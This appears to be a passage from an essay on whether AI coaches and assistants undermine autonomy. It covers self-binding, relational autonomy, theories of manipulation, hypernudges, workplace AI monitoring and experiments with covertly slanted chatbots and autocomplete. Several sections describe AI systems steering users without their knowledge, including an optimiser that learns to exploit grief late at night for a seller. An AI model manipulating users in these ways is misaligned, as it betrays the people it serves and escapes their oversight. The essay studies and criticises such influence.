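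A good proactive coach would be like George. But if the earpiece picks the subject, the moment and the words, and the woman only supplies the voice, she is in much the same position as the chatbot. The three authors disagreed about how much this problem matters. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's earlier view that the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element" of an extended system. Whether this is true of the user seems a reasonable test for a coach that is said to extend its user.

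The extended mind argument is the most demanding of the four. The coach has to be available almost whenever it is relevant, though Clark and Chalmers allow for gaps, since people also lose access to their memories when they sleep or drink. Clark still worries about online services going down, according to New Scientist. The coach also has to be roughly as accurate as memory, and nobody else can be free to rewrite its records. If Otto's notebook had listed the museum on 51st Street, he would have believed it was there. A company that quietly edited the woman's records might therefore change what she believes without persuading her.

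By the same reasoning, users have a claim against people who would take the coach away for the users' own good. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that anyone who disrupts a system people reason with owes them a justification in proportion to what they lose. It adds that users often have evidence that institutions lack about whether the system extends their thinking, supports it or has made them harmfully dependent. Users do know whether they think more clearly with the coach, but they are much worse at noticing slow changes in their own values.

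### Tied to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they follow his earlier order. Philosophers and economists call this self-binding, and it is the clearest case in which overruling what a person wants now can serve what they want on reflection. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would have good reason to make a similar arrangement.

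A coach could do this for much smaller temptations. On Sunday morning, the woman tells her coach, "If I write to my sister about the house after ten at night, hold the message until eight the next morning." At eleven on Thursday night, she learns that her sister has booked an estate agent for Saturday. She types four furious lines, the last accusing her sister of waiting for their mother to die, and presses send. The coach tells her that it is holding the message, as she asked. On Friday morning, she deletes the last line and asks her sister to postpone the visit.

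A standard model of impatience explains why she might want this. It gives a reward the present value V = A/(1 + kD), where A is its value on arrival, D is the delay and k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose the relief of sending the message is worth 5 to her, peace with her sister on Friday morning is worth 20, and k is 0.5 per hour. On Thursday night the relief is immediate and worth 5, while the peace is nine hours away and worth only about 3.6, so she presses send. On Sunday, 110 hours earlier, the relief was worth about 0.09 and the peace about 0.33. She preferred peace by a wide margin then, and she could foresee that she would change her mind.

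Some people will risk their own money to hold themselves to a goal. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose contents they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. About one in nine signed up. Smokers who received the offer were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, which is a large effect if it came entirely from those who signed up. But most smokers declined the offer, so a company cannot assume that users who have a goal want to be held to it.

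Why should what the woman wanted on Sunday outrank what she wants on Thursday? Ulysses had an easy case, because he knew that nothing he heard in the song would be a good reason to steer for the rocks. By Thursday night, the woman has learned something new. If her sister meant to sign a contract at midnight, waiting until eight would be a bad mistake, and the woman would have agreed when she gave the instruction on Sunday. She could add exceptions to the instruction, or let herself release the message by typing out a reason. A delay is also much easier to defend than a refusal, because she can still send the whole message in the morning.

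Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on AI tools for better decisions, proposes a similar tool, a "heated-email guard" that flags an angry message and suggests rewriting it, getting a second opinion or coming back to it after a cooling-off period. The guard is a simple case of what the note calls a "guardian angel", which looks for signs that someone is tired, hurried or upset and steps in when they seem about to do something they will regret. Depending on the risk, it might do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. It might also alert someone the user trusts, if the user has opted in.

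Ulysses's crew carried out an order he had given, whereas Forethought's guardian angel aims at what the user will endorse later. It often has to predict what that will be, and may itself have shaped it. Self-binding therefore justifies holding the woman to instructions she has actually given, but gives much weaker support to a coach that infers what she would have wanted.

Ulysses's crew also stayed loyal to his original order while he shouted at them. An assistant that learns from thumbs up and thumbs down will tend to give in to what the user wants in the moment, since a user whose message it has just blocked is likely to be annoyed. The coach needs only enough judgement to recognise the situation the user described. It doesn't have to be there all day, but it must work on the night she needs it, because she may have stopped guarding against the temptation herself.

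### Depending on other people

Feminist philosophers have long attacked the ideal of self-sufficiency, on which a person who needs a crew is less autonomous than one who can resist unaided. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) brought together much of this work. Its introduction treats people as socially embedded, with identities that form within relationships. People learn to reason, want things and trust their own judgement from parents, friends and teachers, and they continue to need others to maintain these abilities. Some versions of the view hold that relationships help to cause autonomy, and others that being in the right relationships is part of what autonomy is. On either version, merely relying on something does not make the woman less autonomous.

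Clark and Chalmers mention a happy case of such reliance. The basketball coach John Wooden and his wife Nell went to 36 consecutive Final Fours, the last rounds of the American college championship. He rarely remembered a name, so Nell, who rarely forgot one, recognised people for him in the crowded lobbies. Her help does not seem to have eroded his agency.

Simo's comparison with the assistants of the wealthy is also an argument about fairness. The average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands, and she wants everyone to have the support that the rich have. If an executive with a good secretary is still in charge of her life, a bus driver with a good AI assistant should be too.

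The argument is strong for errands. A secretary who books the flights leaves the executive free to decide where to go, but few secretaries advise their employers during family quarrels, as a continuous AI coach could. The executive can also give her secretary orders and dismiss him, and he has no say over what her next assistant will be like. The bus driver can cancel a subscription, but the company decides how the assistant behaves for everyone who keeps one. Access is also unequal so far, since Pulse went first to the subscribers who paid most and Meta sells plans to people who want more than the free version of Muse. If coaching proves a serious advantage, better coaches for people who can pay would widen the gap Simo wants to close.

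Some kinds of dependence undermine autonomy on the relational view too. Its defenders developed it partly to explain how oppressive relationships damage people. Stoljar has argued that preferences a woman forms under oppressive norms of femininity may fail to be autonomous even if she has reflected on them. An earpiece that kept telling the woman to smooth things over, because women usually do, would be passing on such a norm. In later work, Mackenzie argued that autonomy also involves regarding oneself as having the authority to run one's own life, which takes self-trust and self-respect. A coach could build up that self-trust by reminding the woman how well she handled the funeral, but forty small corrections a day could wear it down even if they were all accurate.

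Friends are often wrong and sometimes away, so this argument doesn't require a coach that is always right or always available. It depends much more on the coach being loyal to the woman in a way that respects her right to make up her own mind. Nell Wooden, for example, had no reason to steer her husband towards some people in the lobby and away from others.

### People for whom a prompt opens up the day

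Without prompts, some people would not do certain things at all. *Reducing everyday memory and planning problems by means of a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie, Quirk and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomised crossover trial with 143 people, most of whom had had a brain injury or a stroke. A pager reminded them of everyday tasks such as taking their medicine or going to an appointment. More than 80 per cent of those who finished the 16-week trial did significantly better at their everyday tasks with the pager than before. Most of them were still doing better seven weeks after they gave it back.

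This pager did not weaken its users, because they wanted to take their medicine and the prompt helped them do it. But it only delivered reminders fixed in advance, like Otto's notebook with an alarm. A coach that chose new goals for someone with failing memory would be much harder to defend, because that person may be unable to recall what they wanted before they started using it. As the illness gets worse, they will also find it harder to catch the coach's mistakes, so it has to be more reliable as their need for it grows.

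Some autistic people want help with conversation. Jang, Moharana, Carrington and Begel (2024), in *"It's the only thing I can trust"*, asked 11 autistic adults to put questions about their own social difficulties at work to a GPT-4 chatbot and to a person posing as a chatbot. The participants strongly preferred the real chatbot, but a coach who specialised in helping autistic job-seekers thought some of its advice was questionable. The study had too few participants to show much about how common this preference is. It does show that users and professionals can disagree about what good help is, and the users have the better claim to decide what they want from a conversation.

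Many autistic people already hide their natural manner to pass as non-autistic, which they call masking or camouflaging. Hull, Petrides, Allison and colleagues (2017), in *"Putting on My Best Normal"*, asked 92 autistic adults about masking. They did it to fit in and connect with people, but described it as exhausting, and some felt they were not being their true selves. An earpiece that whispered "look at her" and "smile now" could make masking easier and more or less permanent. Its user would get through more lunches with colleagues without any of them getting to know him.

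The earpiece could instead tell him that a colleague was joking and leave him to respond however he liked. The sociologist Damian Milton has argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, which he calls the double empathy problem. If so, a coach might do as much good by suggesting to the colleague that she say plainly what she means. Relational autonomy also supports this approach, because on that account the obstacle can lie in the relationship as well as in the person. An autistic user might still choose to mask for a job interview, and a loyal coach would help with that and stop when the interview was over.

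### Moral advice on the user's own terms

The most ambitious defenders think AI could make people better by their own moral standards. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018) proposed a system based on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", who knows all the relevant facts, has no personal stake, is not swayed by emotion and judges consistently. For Firth, whatever this observer would approve of is right for everyone. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser is also consistent and detached, but instead of applying one standard to everyone, it works out what follows from the user's own principles, using far more information than the user could handle. They argued that this would increase moral autonomy, because people often act against their own principles through ignorance, prejudice or haste.

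This differs from the earring, which decided what counted as a good life. Suppose the woman tells the adviser that she cares about both honesty and kindness, and asks which of two letters to send her sister. Out of ten, the blunt letter scores 9 for honesty and 2 for kindness, and the gentle one scores 6 and 8. If honesty has weight w and kindness has weight 1 − w, the blunt letter scores 9w + 2(1 − w) in total and the gentle one scores 6w + 8(1 − w). These totals are equal when w is two thirds, so she should send the blunt letter if w is higher than that and the gentle one if it is lower.

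She probably doesn't know whether honesty makes up 60 or 70 per cent of what she cares about here. If the adviser picks a number and announces the answer, it has made the moral decision for her. It could instead do the sums and tell her that the choice depends on whether honesty matters about twice as much as kindness, leaving that judgement to her. This second kind of adviser seems to me the most defensible coach that any of these arguments describes, but its user needs time to think.

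Forethought's sketches mostly follow this pattern. One tool, "deep briefing", would give anyone facing a decision the kind of summary a chief of staff prepares, with the main options, the trade-offs between them and the system's confidence in each point. Another would patiently question people who want to think something through. Forethought also describes tutors that fit a course around the user's day, and feeds that select what people will be glad to have read a few days later. It suggests that some of these tools are angels in the pocket rather than on the shoulder, meaning that they would stay silent until the user called on them.

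Evidence from simpler devices is less encouraging. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers, reports that designers have long hoped to help people become who they want to be, but that fitness and mood trackers often made users anxious and self-critical instead. People may also not want moral advice from a machine. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people expect AI advisers to rely more on utilitarian reasoning, which adds up good and bad consequences, and that they distrust advisers who reason this way. An adviser that faithfully applied its user's non-utilitarian principles might therefore struggle to convince her that it was doing so.

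This argument requires little availability from the coach, because moral advice can wait until the user asks. But the coach must be very accurate, both about the facts and about what the user's principles imply, and Forethought concedes that its more active tools would have to be very reliable before people would tolerate them. Loyalty is a harder problem, because an adviser that is perfectly loyal to a cruel man's principles will help him be cruel more consistently. Forethought accepts that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world, but thinks it is better overall if they decide well by their own standards. It is more worried about similar tools, which it calls "fallen angels", that would constrain or manipulate their users.

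## The view that the wrong lies in manipulation and outside control

A third position objects mainly to disloyalty and treats guidance itself as harmless. Forethought's fallen angels, for example, would do harm because they were disloyal, not because they helped too much. A friend who advises the woman all day may be tiresome but does not wrong her. On this view, whether guidance wrongs her depends on how it influences her and whether the people behind it are accountable to her. Two earpieces could whisper the same sentence to her at the same moment, and only one might wrong her, because an estate agent had tuned it to get the house on the market.

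Some people who hold this view object mainly to manipulation. Others object to the power behind the coach, even if nobody ever misuses it.

### Four accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten tactics that most people would call manipulative. They include exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging, and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on advice. The variety of these tactics makes manipulation hard to define. Some work best in secret, for example, but a person can't be nagged without noticing.

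*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly influences another person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The person is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it. The weakness may be one that most people share, such as going along with the crowd, or one particular to that person. Secrecy matters because people can allow for an influence they know about. The estate agent's coach would fit this account if it had learned that the woman agrees to things when she is tired, and raised the sale late each evening without her noticing the pattern.

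Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* offers the counterexample of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. The adverts seem manipulative although nothing about them is hidden from her. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at covert manipulation. Klenk objects that this view makes manipulation depend on whether the victim sees through it, and so encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining companies.

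According to *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996), people ideally believe what is true, attend to what is relevant, want most to do what they think they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively if he tries to make another person fall short of these ideals, whether or not she notices. In one example, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. What he says is true but irrelevant to their decision.

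Noggle judges whether an attempt to influence someone is manipulative by the influencer's own standards, just as whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. An estate agent who sincerely thought that anyone who inherits a house should be terrified of damp would therefore not be manipulating the woman if he terrified her. Gillian Brock raised with Noggle the similar case of a sincere advertiser who persuades people by non-rational means. Noggle accepted that the advertiser was not a manipulator, but said the conduct might be wrong for other reasons. The case matters for AI coaching because a company's staff may sincerely believe that people ought to use their product all day.

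The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree. As Klenk reports his definition, an influence is more manipulative the less it does to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the other person's ability to reflect and deliberate. This fits the whispered line well, since the woman has only a pause in the conversation to think about it. But plenty of innocent behaviour doesn't engage reflection either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who dress up for a job interview, which tells the employer almost nothing about what they are ordinarily like. Sunstein could reply that a candidate doesn't have to get the interviewer to reflect much on clothes, but then the definition depends heavily on the word "sufficiently", and one needs a separate theory of how much reflection each situation calls for.

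On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether his method shows her any reasons she may have for it. Klenk first called this "careless influence", but changed the term to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "carelessness" made people imagine lazy manipulators when many are clever schemers.

Parenting is the obvious difficulty for this view. A father who gets his two-year-old into her coat by pretending the coat is a bear wants her to be warm, but he picks the game because it works, and it teaches her nothing about the weather. Klenk accepts that such parents manipulate their children and suspects that they are often right to, though many people would hesitate to call this manipulation.

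### Nudges and hypernudges

Nudges are the most familiar borderline case. A nudge steers people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or changing incentives much. An employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, or a cafeteria manager might put the fruit at eye level. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it helps people to reflect. They find the fruit placement plausibly manipulative, because it relies on a bias and works on people who don't notice it, though they add that the benefits might justify it.

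Sunstein, who popularised nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, argues that they are inevitable. Something has to go at eye level, and Pulse has to show some card first. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that many old cities grew gradually without a planner, and that calling the result urban planning adds little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a better reply. Passengers on a packed train cannot help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door to make him miss the interview. Similarly, a company that has to put Pulse's cards in some order is still responsible if it chooses the order that sells most.

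The cafeteria manager arranges one counter for everybody and may leave it unchanged for a year. In *'Hypernudge'*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017) described how data allow a system to keep adjusting a nudge to one person. As a user's behaviour and surroundings change, the software adjusts what she sees. It also sends data about her to the company, which can use them for other purposes, and it revises its approach to her based on trends among all its other users.

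In the notation of the coaching loop, an ordinary nudge gives everyone the same option A. A hypernudge gives person i at time t the option A_it = d_t(S_it), where S_it is the information the system has about her at that moment. The rule d_t has a time subscript because the system keeps revising it as results come in.

Tuning a nudge to each person could make it more powerful. Suppose half of an app's users respond to flattering messages 40 per cent of the time and to worrying ones 10 per cent of the time, and the other half do the reverse. If the company sends everyone the same kind of message, users respond 25 per cent of the time on average, whichever kind it picks. Once the software has learned which kind works better on each user, they respond 40 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and only experiments can show how much tuning adds in practice.

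Companies have had some of the necessary data for years. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which said the company could tell from posts and pictures when teenagers felt "stressed" or "anxious". Facebook said it had never used this information to target adverts at them. An earpiece could detect such feelings much more easily, since it could pick up the strain in a voice as it happened.

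Koralus fears that nudging on this scale could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism". People learn partly by trying different things and seeing how they turn out, and a system that steers everybody could reduce the variety of things they try without forbidding anything. The worry is much more serious if one company steers a billion people than if they use many coaches with different aims. Even a coach that served each user loyally might add to the problem if it gave them all the same advice.

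### Eight versions of the earpiece

Changing three features of the earpiece shows where the accounts of manipulation disagree. The coach explains why the woman should bring up the roof in half of the versions, and says only "Ask about the roof" in the other half.

A coach may be open about its aims and methods, or it may steer the woman without her noticing the pattern, by speaking when she is tired and most likely to go along with it. The coach may also serve the woman, who wants to stay on good terms with her sister, or the estate agent, who wants a quick sale. A coach serving the agent makes the leaking roof seem more urgent than he believes it is.

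| The coach gives | It works | It serves | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Falling short of ideals (Noggle) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Openly | The woman | No | No | No | No |
| Reasons | Openly | The agent | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reasons | Unnoticed | The woman | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Reasons | Unnoticed | The agent | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
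| Only a line | Openly | The woman | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Only a line | Openly | The agent | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Only a line | Unnoticed | The woman | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only a line | Unnoticed | The agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under all four accounts, it is acceptable for the coach to openly give the woman reasons for her own sake, but wrong for it to feed her lines on the agent's behalf without her noticing how it steers her. The accounts nearly agree that steering her unnoticed for the agent is wrong even when the coach gives her reasons, because it gives them when she is least able to weigh them.

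In the other cases, the verdicts depend on different features. For Susser and colleagues, what matters is whether the woman can see how the coach is steering her. For Noggle, it is whether someone is trying to lead her astray, which in these examples only the agent does. Sunstein mainly asks whether she gets a fair chance to think. For Klenk, the agent manipulates her even when he openly gives her reasons, because he gives them only to get a sale and would have used flattery if it had worked better.

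The most interesting disagreement is over a coach that openly serves the woman but gives her only a line to say, which is roughly how the earpiece worked in the original example. Under Klenk's definition, this is manipulation if the designers chose short lines simply because people follow them. But the designers might have chosen short lines because there is no time for more, and have the coach explain each one after the sister has gone home. That would show they cared whether the woman understood her reasons. Klenk also doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition, so a "yes" in his column is best read as a reason to look closer.

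### When nobody intended it

In the examples so far, somebody decided how the coach should work. But suppose the estate agent only tells the software to increase sales. The software tries different prompts on thousands of families and finds that people agree to sell more often if it mentions their dead mother late at night. Nobody at the agency thought of this or knows it is happening.

Accounts of manipulation that require an intention are hard to apply in this case. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, but the software may have no intentions. Noggle says that whoever acts manipulatively is always in a position to know it, but in this case the agency does not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. One could drop the requirement of intention, say that the software manipulates only in a looser sense, or blame the designers for not taking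 enough care to prevent the manipulation.

That last option seems the most useful for judging coaches. The agency told the software what result to achieve and was indifferent to the method, which is close to what Klenk means by manipulation. A company that rewards its coach for thumbs-up ratings, daily use or sales runs the same risk, even if its intentions are good, unless it checks which methods the coach has found.

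Proving that someone has been careless in this way doesn't prove that the woman has lost any autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that only empirical testing can show that manipulative technology causes such a loss. The philosopher Sarah Buss, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, goes further: she thinks that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship.

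But the estate agent would wrong the woman even if his scheme failed and she kept the house, because he would have treated her reasons as what the philosopher Claudia Mills calls "causal levers", a means of getting a result. One can therefore object to a manipulative coach before anyone has measured its effects. Claiming that the coach erodes people's agency is much harder without evidence that it influences them.

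### Power that nobody has used yet

Suppose the woman's coach is acceptable on all four accounts. It tells her what it is doing, gives reasons and serves her own aims. The company that runs it could still change all this overnight, and she might not find out for months.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives the best-known account of what is wrong with such an arrangement. Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices on an arbitrary basis, meaning that nothing forces him to take account of her interests and opinions. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, along with force and threats. On this account, a company that could manipulate its users at will would dominate them even if it never did so.

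On this view, domination depends on how well power over a person is checked. Any passer-by could push the woman into the road, and any friend could lie to her, which might suggest that domination is everywhere. But a passer-by who pushed her would probably go to prison, and a friend who lied would risk losing her. A coaching company also faces checks, including the law, its reputation and the chance that users will leave. These work poorly if nobody outside the company can tell that the coach has changed.

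This complaint is also connected to the worry about deskilling, because losing a skill can make it harder for the woman to leave. In her first month with the earpiece, she can stop using it if she dislikes how the company treats her. If after five years she can't get through a family lunch without it, she will put up with much worse treatment. The company's power over her grows as her skill declines, even if the advice stays just as good. So even someone who thinks losing a skill is harmless in itself has a reason to care about it when a single company controls the replacement.

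The philosopher John Danaher has applied this idea to small everyday decisions. In *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, he warns of "algorithmic micro-domination", adapting a term from Tom O'Shea's work on disabled people, whose carers or institutions may control many small parts of their day. Each decision is too minor to fight in court, but together they can have a large effect on someone's life. Danaher thinks that algorithms for activities such as shopping, exercise and entertainment could subject people to others' power in a similar way. An AI coach that gave forty prompts a day would give 14,600 a year, and it would be hard to sue over any one of them.

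Unlike a care home resident, who may get no breakfast until staff decide to serve it, a phone user can ignore an app's advice to have porridge. Advice that a person can easily refuse is not interference in Pettit's sense. Twenty apps from twenty companies also don't amount to one master, because the companies have different aims and can't coordinate very well. Both points are weaker for a single assistant that covers meals, work and family, because one company decides the purpose of all its prompts, even if the user may still be free to reject each one.

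### The headset at work

Employees usually have much less freedom to ignore a coach. In February 2026, Burger King was testing AI headsets in 500 American restaurants (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). An OpenAI-powered voice called Patty tells workers how to make a dish when they ask, and warns the manager when the drinks machine is running low. The system can also register when workers say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers, which Burger King said it was exploring as a way to improve service. Deseret News (2026) reported that the system starts listening when a customer pulls into the drive-through and stops when the exchange ends. The Jerusalem Post reported that the company planned to expand the system to 7,000 restaurants by the end of the year.

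Burger King described this as coaching and told Durbin that it was "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". Gizmodo reported that managers can ask Patty for a friendliness score for a location or shift. This weakens the company's distinction between coaching and scoring individuals, because if one person works the drive-through window all afternoon, the shift's score mostly reflects her work. She also seems to get little coaching, since the reports describe information about courtesy going to managers, not spoken prompts to workers.

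There is little wrong with Patty on most accounts of manipulation. The influence isn't hidden if workers know what the headset counts, and managers aren't trying to lead anyone astray if they sincerely think that customers deserve politeness. Domination better explains what might be wrong. The employer chooses which words count and who sees the results, and it could start scoring individuals next month. A worker who objects can hardly take off her headset and keep serving. Pettit thought that people under this sort of power learn to anticipate what the powerful want and to placate them. Saying "thank you" partly so that the headset counts it would be a small example.

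Many Domino's delivery drivers have to keep an app called Drivosity open on their own phones for the whole shift, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons*, which draws on reporting by Fast Company. The app scores each trip from 1 to 100. Managers reprimand drivers whose scores fall below 85, and too many low scores can lock a driver out of the app, which in practice means losing the job. "Drivosity can effectively fire people," said Corrin Kearney, who works for Domino's in Texas. Drivers also say nobody clearly explains the scores.

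Fast-food workers more generally complain that such systems overlook what is happening around them, according to QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026). A driver who brakes hard because a dog has run into the road might lose a few points. Few people would sue their employer over that, but the driver could lose the job after enough such trips. This fits the idea of micro-domination much better than a phone that recommends porridge, because the same employer uses the small judgements to make one large decision.

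Employers can also manipulate workers in the ordinary sense. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, mention that Uber has explored ways to influence how its drivers behave. But employers seldom need to manipulate workers whose hours they can cut.

### Agreeing in advance

The obvious defence of a coach that steers people without their noticing is that they agreed to it. Suppose the woman told her earpiece in January, "Help me keep the peace with my sister, however you can, and don't stop to explain." If in March it waits until she has eaten before it mentions the house, it is doing as she asked. It does not need her consent again, just as Ulysses's crew did not need to consult him again once the Sirens began to sing.

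Consent sometimes makes hidden influence acceptable. People who buy tickets for a magic show want the magician to mislead them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back. If a friend plays on her emotions to keep her away, he supports a decision she made autonomously, though a way that isn't manipulative would still be better. If Tonya had asked him beforehand to do whatever it took, most people would probably judge him even less harshly.

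But the woman agreed to something fairly specific. She wanted peace with her sister, which does not cover a prompt that nudges her towards a quick sale. Ulysses knew about the mast, the ropes and the wax before he gave his order, but in January she could not have known which methods the coach would discover by October. It might have learned, for example, that she gives way whenever it reminds her how lonely she was after the funeral. In the notation used earlier, she accepted the coach when it followed rule d_1, and by the autumn it follows d_300.

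Hidden prompts also make it hard for her to tell whether the coach has kept to the agreement, and she can't object to a prompt that goes too far if she never notices it. A record she could read afterwards would help if it showed what the coach was trying to achieve as well as what it said. She could then agree to an hour of hidden steering and still find out later how she was steered.

Consent is weaker still at work. A Domino's driver who installs the app because the job requires it has technically agreed to it. For Pettit, even freely given consent would not be enough, because he rejected the idea that people can make a master's power harmless by contracting into it. He thought power is acceptable when the people subject to it can always contest it effectively. The driver would need to be able to see why a score was low and get someone to correct it.

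Asking for consent periodically would deal with some of these problems. The earring warned its wearers only once. A better coach could ask the woman every January whether she wants to continue, and tell her what it has learned to do since the last time. But medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. By the second January the coach will have learned a great deal about how to get her to say yes, so someone else should probably ask the question.

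## How far hidden AI influence moves people

Hidden steering can erode a person's autonomy only if it affects them. In experiments so far, the measured effect has varied widely, depending mostly on how much of the influence people received and how soon afterwards researchers measured it. Unnoticed prompts might work better than open advice, because people don't resist what they don't notice.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

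*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden influence in conditions close to everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot much like ChatGPT and paid American voters to use it. After four weeks to get used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For 1,422 of them, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to bring up universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation touched on topics such as jobs, money or taxes. Over the next eight weeks, it was to add a sentence or two each time, arguing against the user's original view of the policy. The researchers chose this topic because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it fits naturally into conversations about money.

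Everyone else used the chatbot without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of these people to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey, and about 81 per cent of the 632 took that survey.

The hidden arguments moved people by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 for the open conversation. The researchers also treated answers to one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as votes. Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. The 1-point shift may not be real, since the margin of error ran from 1.6 points away from the position argued for to 3.7 points towards it.

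To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, which puts the average person who had it above about 64 per cent of people who did not. The hidden arguments had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, which puts the average person who received them above about 51 per cent of those who did not.

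People received very little persuasion over the eight weeks. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, or roughly two per person. When it did, the sentences that mentioned it came to a median of 54 words, against 212 in the open chat. Four in ten people never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to create openings. On a rough count, the average person in the hidden group read about 120 words on basic income in two months, fewer than the open group read in one sitting.

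Limited exposure to the arguments explains only part of the difference. The secret instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07 standard deviations for those people, or a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings met more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but moved no further.

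The effect may fade with time, which may explain some of the rest. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099, roughly three times the overall figure. This only hints at fading, because these people may differ from the others in ways that affect the result.

### Why open argument works so well

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how persuasive AI systems and people were in nearly 19,000 text conversations. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a British policy, the AI systems moved people by about 14 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by about 8 points after eight hours of paid preparation. In a separate test, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift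 by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted an AI system to human speed and replies of about 55 words, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. An earpiece can't give the woman long, fact-filled replies while her sister waits for an answer. But even the restricted system moved people by nearly 10 points, so short messages can still persuade, at least when the whole conversation is about the subject.

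These effects also faded. The AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and their effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A daily coach could renew its influence before it wore off, which the chatbot in the eight-week experiment had little opportunity to do.

### Putting words in people's mouths

Writing assistants resemble the earpiece more closely, because they offer people words to use as their own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two thirds of them had help from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had secretly set to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue in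 its favour as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of the people with that assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments, with 2,582 people in all, by a Cornell team that was led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and included several of the same researchers. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools while an AI assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words that favoured one side. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to that side than those of people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list changed people's opinions less.

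In the second experiment, the team asked people for their opinions on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty several weeks before the writing task. People who wrote with the slanted assistant moved away from their earlier answers, but the control group did not.

One open conversation in the basic income experiment also moved opinions by about half a point, so hidden influence can be as strong as open argument, at least for a few minutes. The writers were concentrating on the topic, saw suggestions throughout, and answered the survey soon afterwards. The chatbot users saw a passing remark about basic income while doing something else, often weeks before the survey. This suggests that attention and timing matter much more than secrecy, although neither study compared the same message in hidden and open forms.

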